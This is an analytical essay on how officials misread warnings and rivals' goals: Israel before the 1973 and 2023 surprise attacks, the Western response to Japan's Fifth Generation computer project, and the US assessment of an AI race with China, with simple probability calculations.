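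Two days later Zeira told the cabinet that it would be illogical for Egypt to open fire. Several ministers disliked relying so heavily on logic, and one, Zerach Warhaftig, thought that in the long run the Egyptians were behaving very logically. Meir's view was "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might". The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) argues that Israel's main failure was to miss Sadat's change of strategy, and that the politicians and generals were as much to blame for this as the intelligence officers. The December minutes support this, since those present discussed whether Sadat would be foolish enough to start a war he would lose, rather than what he might gain from a limited one.

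### How officials explained the warnings

| Date | Sign | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 1972 | Reports that Sadat has ordered an attack | War would be illogical, though small raids are possible |
| April–May 1973 | Reports of an attack planned for May | Egypt knows that it is the weaker side |
| September 1973 | Syria masses troops, and King Hussein of Jordan warns Meir in person | Syria fears an Israeli attack after losing a dozen aircraft in an air battle |
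| 1–5 October 1973 | Egypt brings an unprecedented force up to the canal | Egypt is holding an exercise, as it has before |
| 4–5 October 1973 | The Soviet Union flies its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria | The Soviets have quarrelled with their hosts, or expect Israel to attack |

Each of these explanations was plausible, since Syria had lost the aircraft and Egypt did hold large exercises. But by the first week of October, three of them had to be true together to account for all the signs, whereas a single plan for war would explain them all. Kaufmann took a run of worst-case answers as a mark of threat inflation, and a run of reassuring answers should arouse the same suspicion.

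Some junior officers suspected an attack. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in Southern Command, wrote at the start of October that the exercise might be cover for one, but his superior did not pass the paper on. The commission also heard that an officer had been reprimanded for giving a warning, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*. On 5 October Military Intelligence still described the probability of war as low, or even "lower than low".

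That night Marwan met the head of the Mossad in London and told him war would begin the next day. At about 4.30 in the morning Zeira passed on the warning and said the attack would come at six in the evening. It came four hours earlier, when Israel had barely begun to call up its reserves.

### The false alarm of May

The alarm of spring 1973 made the October warnings easier to dismiss. On 24 April Zeira told the cabinet that Egypt was very unlikely to open fire in May, as Shalom (2024) recounts. The chief of staff, David Elazar, took the reports more seriously, so he raised the army's readiness, called up some reservists and sped up the creation of new units. These measures cost tens of millions of Israeli pounds, and no attack came.

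The quiet month was fairly weak evidence for the concept. Suppose an analyst was 80% sure of the concept in April. If it was right, there would be no war in May. If it was wrong, she thought there was still a two in three chance of a quiet May, because Sadat might wait for Syria or for more Soviet weapons. The quiet was therefore 1.5 times as likely if the concept was right, and her confidence should have risen from 80% to about 86%. Zeira's reputation rose far more than this evidence justified, because he had been right when the chief of staff was wrong.

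How the analyst records a false alarm also matters. A few weeks after the meetings of December 1972, Israel learned that Sadat had for the moment given up his plan to open fire. If she records only that there was no war, the episode slightly favours the concept that he would not attack without bombers. But she could record that Sadat ordered an attack without those bombers and then called it off. If she thinks such a report is five times as likely when the concept is wrong, her confidence in the concept should fall from 80% to 44%. Historians still disagree about whether Sadat also meant to attack in May 1973.

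A false alarm also makes the next precaution seem harder to justify. Most of Israel's soldiers were reservists, and calling them up took workers out of the economy, while Egypt kept a large standing army and could hold one exercise after another. Israel could not mobilise for every exercise, so it had to discount some alarms. The October deployment, however, was larger than any before it, and the commission thought Elazar should have asked for a partial mobilisation at the beginning of that week.

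### What the Agranat Commission found

The commission gave three reasons for the failure. Military Intelligence had clung to the concept, and had explained away the warnings because of it. Zeira had also promised the army that he could always give enough notice of an all-out war to call up the reserves, and the commission found no grounds for that promise.

The promise of a warning did as much harm as the concept. The army had relied on it so completely that it had no detailed plan for the regular forces to hold both fronts alone after a surprise attack. A country can survive misjudging its enemy's intentions if it has prepared for being wrong, but the promise had made such preparations seem unnecessary.

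The commission recommended removing Zeira, his deputy Arye Shalev and two other intelligence officers, and ending Elazar's appointment. It found that Dayan had not been obliged to order more than his generals advised, and praised Meir for ordering full mobilisation on the morning of the attack. The public was also angry at the political leaders, and Meir resigned within days of the report.

The commission also objected that the chief of staff, the defence minister and the cabinet had all depended on one organisation's assessment. Over the following years, the Mossad and the foreign ministry built up research departments to offer rival assessments. Military Intelligence created a small devil's advocate unit called Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite may be true". Its officers could argue against any prevailing view and send their papers directly to senior decision-makers. Analysts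 also gained the right to bypass their superiors when sending dissenting papers.

By 2023 many Israelis thought these measures had worked. Milshtein (2026) recalls in *50 years and one day* that senior defence officials said in speeches marking the war's fiftieth anniversary that intelligence officers now thought in a fundamentally different way.

### Hamas behind the barrier

On 7 October 2023 roughly 5,000 fighters from Hamas and a smaller group, Islamic Jihad, broke out of Gaza, killed around 1,200 people and abducted 252, according to *Knesset takes step toward state inquiry into Oct. 7 attack* (Benson, 2026). The army's first inquiries, published in early 2025 and summarised in TRT World's *Israeli army admits 'colossal failure' in October 7 probe*, found that commanders had regarded Gaza as a secondary threat. They had thought that Hamas was deterred and wanted calm for economic reasons,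 and that intelligence would give warning of any attack.

Some evidence supported this view too. Hamas had stayed out of Islamic Jihad's fights with Israel in August 2022 and May 2023, and had seemed eager for more Gazans to work in Israel. But an enemy preparing a large surprise attack would also have avoided small fights, so Hamas's restraint was weak evidence against an attack. The belief also supported Israel's policy of not striking Hamas during those fights, which was meant to separate it from Islamic Jihad and made sense only if Hamas preferred quiet.

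Israel had meanwhile finished a barrier around Gaza with cameras, underground sensors and remotely operated guns. The army relied on the barrier so heavily that it stationed fewer troops behind it. Eighteen soldiers died in the area of the Paga outpost, which fell to Hamas in 2023. An inquiry into the outpost's fall, reported in Ynet's *IDF probe*, found that Hamas struck the surveillance systems first and that the defenders had trained mainly for disturbances at the fence, not a large raid.

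The army also had Hamas's plan for a mass above-ground assault to overrun the Gaza Division, the force guarding the border. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, a report on an inquiry led by the retired general Roni Numa, says that Israeli intelligence obtained an outline in 2018 and a detailed version, which the army called "Jericho Wall", in May 2022. Most senior officers thought the plan described forces Hamas hoped to build one day. In its most extreme scenario, Southern Command assumed that several dozen attackers would cross at six to eight points. The army was focused on Hamas's rockets, and the Operations Directorate discussed the plan only twice in 2022. Southern Command gave a mass assault one page in a paper of about sixty, calling it a "raid".

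Several officers who read the 2022 version did not know about the one from 2018. That mattered because a plan an enemy has refined for four years and rehearsed is more likely to be serious than a new one. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, said he had not heard of the plan until the war had begun.

Raad Saad, the Hamas commander who drew up the plan for the 2023 attack, opposed carrying it out because he expected Israel's response to destroy Gaza and bring Hamas down. He lost his post in the dispute. Israeli analysts had reasoned much as he did about the consequences, and much like the war minister whom Sadat dismissed in 1972. In both cases the enemy leader heard the argument against war from one of his own commanders and overruled him.

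### The last warnings

In September 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, insisted that the plan was ready for use. The army has identified her only as "V." Fabian's *Lt. Col. Aryeh Amidror named as Gaza Division intel officer* describes a dossier that the unit issued on 19 September about Hamas exercises in raiding towns and holding hostages. V. followed it with an email warning that "the sword is coming". She suggested that commanders plan how to cope with an attack, since they would probably not have time to prevent one. Amidror, the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, dismissed her warnings as "completely imaginary".

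On the night of 6 October 2023, fighters in Gaza switched on a large number of Israeli SIM cards at almost the same time. JNS's *How Israel’s brightest minds failed to sound the alarm* reports that Israeli agencies had seen this before, including at Passover 2022, and had concluded each time that Hamas was holding a drill. According to Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024), this time there were far more cards over a wider area, but officers kept the same working assumption. Israel Hayom (2026) reports that senior officers agreed during the night that the chance of an attack in the coming hours was "very low, almost zero".

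Hamas's activity around Passover 2022 may have been preparation for a real attack rather than a drill. Ynet reports that wartime investigations found Hamas had come close to launching its plan at least twice in the two years before the October 2023 attack, around the Passover and Independence Day holidays. If so, Israeli officers repeated the mistake of December 1972 by recording an attack the enemy had called off as a false alarm, then using it to explain away signs of the next one.

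### How the remedies performed

The Israeli military's devil's advocate unit challenged the view that Hamas wanted quiet. In a letter described in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, the unit's head recalled doing so four times in the weeks before the attack. He circulated papers to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, and repeated the argument at two meetings. He expected Hamas to start a confrontation soon because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He wrote the letter in December, after the attack, but the dated papers make his account easy to check.

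His warning had no visible effect, probably partly because readers expect a devil's advocate to disagree whether or not the prevailing view is wrong. Such disagreement therefore tells them little, and experiments on assigned dissent have found the same weakness. His case, as he described it, was about Hamas's motives, while V.'s was about its plan and training. The two cases would have strengthened each other, but there is no sign that anyone combined them.

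In the weeks before the attack, the army had also set up "red teams" to question its main assumptions about Hamas. At the end of September they largely endorsed the view that Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, was pragmatic and did not want escalation. Their further conclusions were due in November. Such an exercise can do harm when it confirms a wrong belief, because officers can then say they have tested it.

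Rival assessment bodies helped little because they had little intelligence to assess. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for an American defence research institute, found that the Mossad and the domestic security service, Shin Bet, had collected little of note on Hamas's plans. Political leaders had given priority to Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank, and the agencies had moved resources away from Gaza. Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios a year before the attack, according to a New York Times report cited in JNS's *IDF was aware of unusual Hamas activity hours before Oct 7 attack*.

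Israel had also gone back to assuming that it was certain to be warned of an attack, although the commission had condemned that assumption in 1974. Under the decision rule given earlier, even a few per cent chance of an invasion would have justified a precaution as small as stationing several more companies on the border.

### Belief, deception or misconduct

Egypt's exercise fooled Israeli analysts in 1973 largely because they already thought that Egypt could not mean to fight. Some Israelis blame the enemy's skill for the surprise, and Egyptian secrecy was certainly tight. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* reports evidence to the commission that at least 93% of Egypt's officers did not know about the attack two days before it. Zeira later argued that Marwan had been a double agent who planted the concept. Marwan's warning on the last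 night counts against this, though a double agent might have given a late warning to protect his credibility. Deception explains even less about the surprise of 2023 than about that of 1973, because Israel had Hamas's plan, although Hamas hid its decision to attack and the date.

The historian Uri Bar-Joseph puts more of the blame for 1973 on Zeira. Israel had a secret listening system, the "special means", for use when war threatened, and only Zeira could order it switched on, according to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*. From June 1973 technicians switched it on for only a few hours every few weeks, to test it. Bar-Joseph's *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013) uses declassified papers to show that Israel's leaders were confused about whether the system was working. He considers this confusion the missing explanation for why Israel did not mobilise despite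 having so much information. Leaders who thought the system was on could wrongly take the lack of warnings from it as evidence against war.

The charge that Zeira deliberately misled his superiors is not settled. Raz questions it in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, and also asks how likely the system was to have given a warning at all. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* goes further, arguing that the documents show that the whole story of the concept is false and that the commission needed a charge against the intelligence officers. This argument is hard to reconcile with the commission's evidence about Shalev. He testified that he had been flexible about the concept, but his department's papers never departed from it.

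Fixed belief and individual conduct both seem necessary to explain the 1973 failure. The belief explains why so many capable people accepted that Egypt was only holding an exercise, and Zeira's control of the listening system may explain why nobody checked. But he had been in his post for only a year and had inherited the concept.

Individual conduct explains much less about 2023 than about 1973. The Arabic newspaper Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reports preliminary findings from Numa's inquiry that the belief in a deterred Hamas lasted through three chiefs of staff and several heads of Military Intelligence. Removing one person is unlikely to change a belief that lasted through so many changes of leadership. Bar-Joseph says in Milshtein's article that many people in Military Intelligence gave warning in 1973 and its chief ignored them, while in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. Amidror, whom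 the army dismissed, has filed objections to its blaming him personally, according to Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (2026). The findings about his superiors at least partly support his objections, although he had more detailed warnings than most of them did.

### The inquiries since

An expert committee that reviewed the army's inquiries found that army units had held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" before the attack. TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'* reports that the committee judged the failure to be long-standing and organisational. Numa said publicly in July 2026 that he was shocked that serious people had thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and understood the culture, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026).

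The army declared its investigations finished on 4 October 2026. Eyal Zamir, who had succeeded Halevi as chief of staff, gave V. a certificate for her "intellectual courage" and said the army was now building its strategy around readiness for a surprise war, according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026). An army that is ready for a surprise war no longer has to be right about its enemy's intentions, so this strategy deals with the fault that the Agranat Commission's remedies left in place. But it is expensive, and Zamir wants a larger army to carry it out. Ynet's *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability* reports that dozens of intelligence reservists have complained to the state comptroller that the directorate still silences dissent.

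None of the army's inquiries examined the politicians. Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister at the time of the attack, has opposed a state commission like Agranat's, arguing that it would be biased. On 25 November 2026 parliament voted 65 to 50 to give preliminary approval to a bill that would create one. Three more readings remain.

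## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the Western response, 1981–1993

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a ten-year project to develop computers that could reason and converse. Many people in the United States and Europe, including officials, took the published plan as a forecast, and their governments spent far more on responding to the project than Japan spent on it. Forty years later, Israeli officers who had Hamas's plan of attack made the opposite mistake, thinking it described what Hamas hoped to do one day.

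### The plan

MITI called the project Fifth Generation Computer Systems because engineers counted four earlier generations of hardware, from vacuum tubes to dense silicon chips. It presented the plan to Japanese and foreign specialists in Tokyo in October 1981, and the next year set up a research institute, ICOT, with Japanese computer firms. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), the technical aim was to build large parallel computers, which divide a task among many processors, and apply them to artificial intelligence using logic programming.

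In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules instead of a sequence of instructions. Given the facts that Anna is Ben's parent and Ben is Carla's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Anna is Carla's grandparent. For a harder question, the computer may have to try thousands of rules, and giving different rules to different processors seemed natural. MITI's planners hoped that such machines would eventually understand speech, translate between languages and give expert advice. They also wanted to answer the charge that Japan relied on imported ideas, so they promised original research and said they would share the results with other countries.

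*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the staff at around 100 young engineers and the cost at ¥54.15 billion over 1982–92, or about $417 million. That is roughly $42 million a year, or less at early-1980s exchange rates, when the yen was weaker. The encyclopaedia article *Fifth Generation Computer* estimates that yearly spending never reached 1% of the electronics and communications industry's research spending.

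### How a goal became a forecast

Japan's success with memory chips gave foreigners some reason to take MITI seriously, but it was weak evidence that Japan could build a computer that could reason and converse, as MITI proposed. Japanese firms had come to dominate the memory chip market with the help of an earlier MITI project. Carl Hewitt, an American computer scientist and a critic of logic programming, writes in *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009) that the ministry hoped to extend this victory to the whole computer industry. But memory chips already existed when Japanese firms set out to make them better and more cheaply, while nobody had yet built the kind of computer MITI proposed.

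The alarm owed a lot to *The Fifth Generation* (1983), a book by Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck. Expert systems are programs that apply a specialist's knowledge, encoded as rules. In an extract printed by Creative Computing (1984), Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that the Japanese were "planning the miracle product", knowledge, and would sell it as other nations sell energy or food. Within a few lines they moved from describing a plan to predicting its success, writing that the Japanese were "going to give the world" the new computers.

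The idea spread well beyond specialists. A column in Compute! (1983), a magazine for home-computer users, discussed the book and also noted that the big names in personal computers were still American. A trade article, *Intelligent supercomputers*, called the project "the Japanese computer sputnik" in its subtitle. Unlike Sputnik, which was already in orbit when it frightened Americans, the Fifth Generation was still a plan with a budget and a new institute.

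A rival's published goal is good evidence of its intentions but poor evidence of its future capabilities. Suppose that in 1981, before the announcement, an analyst gave Japan a 5% chance of building the promised machine by 1992. Suppose also that MITI had a 90% chance of announcing the goal if the project was going to succeed, and a 50% chance if it was going to fail, because grand goals attract money and talented staff. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, so the announcement should raise the analyst's estimate from 5% to about 9%. Anyone who became nearly certain of success was treating the announcement as a result, and readers of China's 2017 AI plan could make the same mistake.

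### Changing the enemy and keeping the budget

The main American response came from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, traces how the agency's programme came to be justified. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, believed that low spending in the 1970s had held the field back. He asked for a major increase in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was unveiling its plan.

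DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, came to think that the Japanese mainly wanted machine translation and that their project was not a major threat. But the project gave him, in Roland and Shiman's words, "a potent political lever" for getting new funding.

Kahn's draft of September 1982 proposed spending between $648 million and $730 million over six years, and cited competition with Japan as the justification. He wrote that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology, and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". His draft of May 1983 gave the Soviet Union instead of Japan as the reason for the programme, and put the cost of the first phase at $689 million, the midpoint of the earlier range.

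DARPA published its plan, *Strategic Computing*, in October 1983 and put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million. The plan's summary and opening chapters justify the programme by the need to defend against "massed forces" and by benefits to the American economy, and do not mention Japan. DARPA made its list of related programmes, including foreign ones, available only to readers with security clearance.

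If fear of Japan had determined the budget, the amount should have changed when the enemy did. Roland and Shiman's evidence therefore suggests that DARPA wanted the money before it had found a reason for it. Their account of Cooper's private doubts is less reliable, because they did their research after the Japanese project had ended, when it was easy to claim never to have feared it.

Others seem to have been sincerely alarmed. Richard DeLauer, Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, took the Japanese project very seriously. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, recalled that when he learned of the plan he "got on the horn and started screaming" to company presidents. His laboratory depended on DARPA funding, so he also had a financial interest in the response.

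Cooper tested the idea privately with members of Congress and their aides, who were receptive but told him to bring a clear, hard-hitting proposal. He announced the programme to Congress in April 1983, linking it to both President Reagan's military build-up and congressional worries about Japanese competition. Concern about Japan could therefore help to sell the programme even after Kahn had removed Japan from its justification.

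Some contemporaries were sceptical. Cooper blamed computer companies' indifference to his proposal on a lack of vision, although many were already paying for joint research of their own. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, attacked the larger claims in Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book in an October 1983 review. In the message *New Generation computing*, sent to an online discussion group, Newman (1983) compared statements by Kahn and by Tohru Moto-oka, a leader of the Japanese project, and pointed out that the Japanese said they wanted to solve human and social problems. That was a fair point about Japan's intentions, but it had no bearing on whether the machines would work.

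### What existed and what DARPA promised

DARPA separated results from hopes more carefully than Feigenbaum and McCorduck did. It claimed in its plan that expert systems had matched capable people at analysing situations, and mentioned a rule-based system aboard the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*. The table compares the state of the art in 1983 with DARPA's targets. It draws on the published plan and on figures that Roland and Shiman take from the plan and from Kahn's May draft.

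| Measure | State in 1983 | Target | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules an expert system applies per second | 50–100 | 12,000 | 120–240 times |
| Instructions per second, for machine vision | 30–40 million | 10–100 billion | 250–3,300 times |
| Inferences per second, on logic machines | 10,000 | 100 million | 10,000 times |
| Signal-processing operations per second | 10–50 million | 1 trillion | 20,000–100,000 times |
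| Processors in a commercial parallel computer | usually fewer than 10 | 1,000 | more than 100 times |

DARPA expected better circuits to make ordinary single-processor machines only 20 to 30% faster each year. Over ten years that compounds to between

1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6 times and 1.3¹⁰ ≈ 14 times

Nearly all the remaining improvement had to come from parallel computing and specialised machines. DARPA admitted that practical experience of parallel systems was "still very limited", and in a July 1983 draft it conceded that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", whose timing nobody can predict. Japan needed breakthroughs of much the same kind, so the Americans, knowing their own difficulties, should have doubted Japan's timetable too.

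### What the West built

| Programme | Sponsor | Period | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing | DARPA | 1983–93 | $1 billion on top of existing research |
| MCC | American companies | from 1983 | $300 million in about eight years |
| Alvey | British government and industry | 1984–90 | £350 million, including £200 million from the government |
| ESPRIT, first phase | European Community and industry | from 1984 | 1.5 billion ECU (European currency units), half from the Community |

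At the exchange rates of the time, this comes to roughly $3 billion, about seven times the cost of the Fifth Generation project. The comparison is loose, because much of the European money went on chips, software and office systems that ICOT did not work on. Even so, Kahn's warning that Japan would outspend the United States five to one looks badly wrong. DARPA's plan provided $50 million for the first year of Strategic Computing, $95 million for the second and $150 million for the third, against Japan's annual average of $42 million. Even if Japanese firms matched that with their own money, the total would still have been below DARPA's second-year figure.

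William Norris, the chairman of Control Data Corporation, called a meeting of eighteen industry leaders in early 1982, partly because of Dertouzos's warnings. The meeting led to the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which had nineteen member companies when it opened in September 1983. Members chose which projects to fund, and a project's funders had exclusive use of its patents for three years. In 1984, fear of Japanese competition led Congress to relax antitrust law for joint research. The new law did not depend on whether the Fifth Generation succeeded, and by 1991 companies had registered more than 173 joint research consortia.

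Japan invited Britain to take part in its project, and a British delegation went to the Tokyo conference in October 1981. But Britain's main computer maker, ICL, was already negotiating with Fujitsu to secure its survival, and those talks suggested that the two countries could collaborate only in narrow areas. A committee under John Alvey of British Telecom recommended a national programme instead. ESPRIT, the European research programme, was only partly a response to the Fifth Generation, since the European Commission had already been discussing joint research with Europe's largest electronics firms.

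### How the projects ended

The Japanese project reached its planned end in 1992, and ICOT spent another year completing and evaluating the work. The project had built a series of parallel computers and a large body of software, but no machine that could reason and converse as the early publicity had promised. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project, acknowledged that critics at home and abroad were saying "we have failed to achieve such grand goals". MITI offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

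Wolfgang Bibel, a German AI researcher, reviewed the project's results in June 1992. His *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel 1992) put the economic impact so far at "probably close to zero", though he thought this was the wrong test for basic research and that the long-term impact might be enormous. He credited ICOT with showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both hardware and software, and with large gains from parallel computing. He also argued that the public had mistaken the project's broad vision for its final target. This is partly fair, but MITI had promoted that vision, so it was understandable that foreign governments took it seriously.

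The project struggled partly because logic programming was harder to combine with parallel computing than the planners had hoped. Prolog, the best-known logic language, tries one rule and, if that fails, goes back and tries another. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* explains that ICOT switched to "committed choice" languages, in which the program takes the first rule that passes a test and abandons the alternatives. This made it easier to coordinate many processors, but the languages no longer searched for answers automatically, which had been much of Prolog's appeal for AI.

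Hewitt writes in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) that the strategy "backfired" because Japanese companies refused to turn ICOT's hardware into products. He had long opposed ICOT's approach, but the companies' reluctance makes sense, because ordinary workstations were getting faster and cheaper every year.

Strategic Computing did not achieve machine intelligence either. Roland and Shiman describe how its managers dropped the weaker parts and continued the stronger ones under the name "high performance computing". The Alvey programme finished in 1990, the year Fujitsu bought 80% of ICL. ESPRIT continued through several phases until 1998, and MCC's members voted to dissolve it in 2000.

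All these programmes paid for useful work. Japan gained a generation of researchers in fields where it previously had few. DARPA's money supported early self-driving vehicles and the Connection Machine, a parallel computer with up to 65,536 very simple processors. Governments might reasonably have funded this research even if Japan had announced nothing. Under the decision rule given earlier, these benefits lowered the net cost of acting, so even a small chance of Japanese success could have justified the spending.

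But selling the research as a response to a threat affected how DARPA did it. Kahn had wanted to support promising fields and see what came of them. Cooper insisted on specific military applications with dates, because he thought Congress wouldn't fund anything vaguer. Roland and Shiman think that aiming at precise targets slowed the research.

### An assessment that nobody withdrew

No Western government seems to have formally withdrawn the belief that Japan was about to take the lead in AI. American intelligence agencies had to revise their estimates of the missile gap because they had published numbers for particular years, and analysts could count the launchers in satellite images. Officials who worried about the Fifth Generation had a book, some speeches and a draft budget, none of which gave a probability that the project would succeed, so there was no estimate to correct in 1992.

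Kahn had removed Japan from the American programme's justification nine years earlier, before ICOT had produced enough results to judge, so that change cannot count as a revision in response to evidence. Bibel came closest to formally reassessing the West's fear of Japan's research, but he was evaluating the research itself.

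## The American assessment that China is racing for AI leadership, 2017–2026

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030. American officials have since come to believe that China is racing the United States for that lead, and they have based export controls, military budgets and arguments against regulation on that assessment. Nobody can yet settle it the way analysts eventually settled the missile gap, by counting launchers, because 2030 has not come and American officials disagree about what winning would mean.

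### From a Chinese goal to an American premise

Under the 2017 plan, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. Like MITI's 1981 announcement, the plan stated goals rather than results.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history, identifies this document as the origin of American fears of losing. Some people soon made claims that went far beyond the plan. Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as capable people.) One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

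The National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, was more careful. In its 2021 final report, it judged that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States within a decade if trends did not change. The commission compared the two countries' talent, research, companies and chips. Because its forecast included a condition and a rough date, later readers can check it. The commission also recommended a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI.

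In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went much further and called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The commission offered little evidence that Beijing had such a programme.

The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of March 2025 stayed closer to China's published goal. The agencies judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030, but they gave no probability that the strategy would succeed. The goal they described was influence, which China could gain by selling cheap, useful software without building AGI.

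Four months later the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which opens with the statement that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". By then officials treated the race as a premise that needed no demonstration.

### Four claims in one

People who say that China is racing usually mean that China can build advanced AI, that its best models are close behind America's, that its government intends to reach AGI first, and that whoever gets there first will gain lasting dominance. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

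Hardly anyone disputes that China is capable in AI. Its companies publish models that people worldwide download and use, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree in China.

The evidence that Beijing intends to reach AGI first is thin. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and is mostly about spreading AI through existing industries. The five-year plan of March 2026 includes only a commitment to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which were also useful to countries that did not invent them.

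A goal's absence from a public plan is weak evidence that the government isn't pursuing it, since a secret programme would be left out too. But Chinese ministries and provinces also use these plans to decide what to work on, so omitting the main goal would hinder work on it. Transformer's better evidence is that the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. Such an effort would be hard to hide because of the chips, buildings and electricity it would take.

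Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In June 2026 Zhipu's founder told Elon Musk that China would match Anthropic's best model within the year (Shen, 2026, *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*). Rendall and his colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", but intentions can change much faster than a chip industry can.

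The claim that being first would be decisive depends on the theory that AI systems could improve themselves very quickly, which has never happened. If they could, a lead of a few months might grow until no rival could close it. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and his colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence. Others expect spies to make any lead short-lived. Some of President Trump's advisers reject the premise, including Sriram Krishnan, who called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

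Joining the four claims together makes the whole less likely than any part. Suppose someone is 95% sure that China is capable, and puts the other claims, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, at 80%, 40% and 50%. The chance that all four are true is

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.50 ≈ 15%

Few policies depend on all four claims. A government that wants to keep advanced chips from the Chinese army has to show only that China can use them. The 2024 statement by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that "the free world's very survival is at stake" does depend on all four, or something close to them.

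### Why the gap has no agreed measure

Published estimates of how far China is behind the United States look quite different, even when made within a few months of one another. This ought to be the easiest of these questions to answer, because anyone can test the models.

| Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, general index | since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
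| Open and closed models, same index | since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Open and closed models, by length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Best open model and closed models, cyber tasks | second half of 2026 | 6–7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Best scores on LiveBench | October 2026 | 3% |
| Best scores on the Artificial Analysis index | November 2026 | 28% |

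The seven-month figure comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one index and dates each model by its public release. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. The four-month estimate is also Epoch AI's, but it compares open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. Most of the best open models are Chinese, so people often quote this estimate as if it measured the gap between the countries. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, makes the same comparison for hacking skills alone.

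Even within one index, points and months do not convert neatly. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a gap of eight points would take

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

to close, but Epoch AI gives an average lag of four. Both can be right if the frontier has recently risen faster than its average, or in jumps. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes a related problem. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 today, and that American models scored 148 ten months ago and 152 six months ago. Matching it to the weaker American model gives a lag of ten months, and matching it to the stronger one gives six. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's results and compare the lines.

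Fitted trend lines also have weaknesses. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the 4.4-month estimate, which Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, derived from the length of task that models can complete. Mozilla also calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would overtake closed ones in about a year, which few people would expect.

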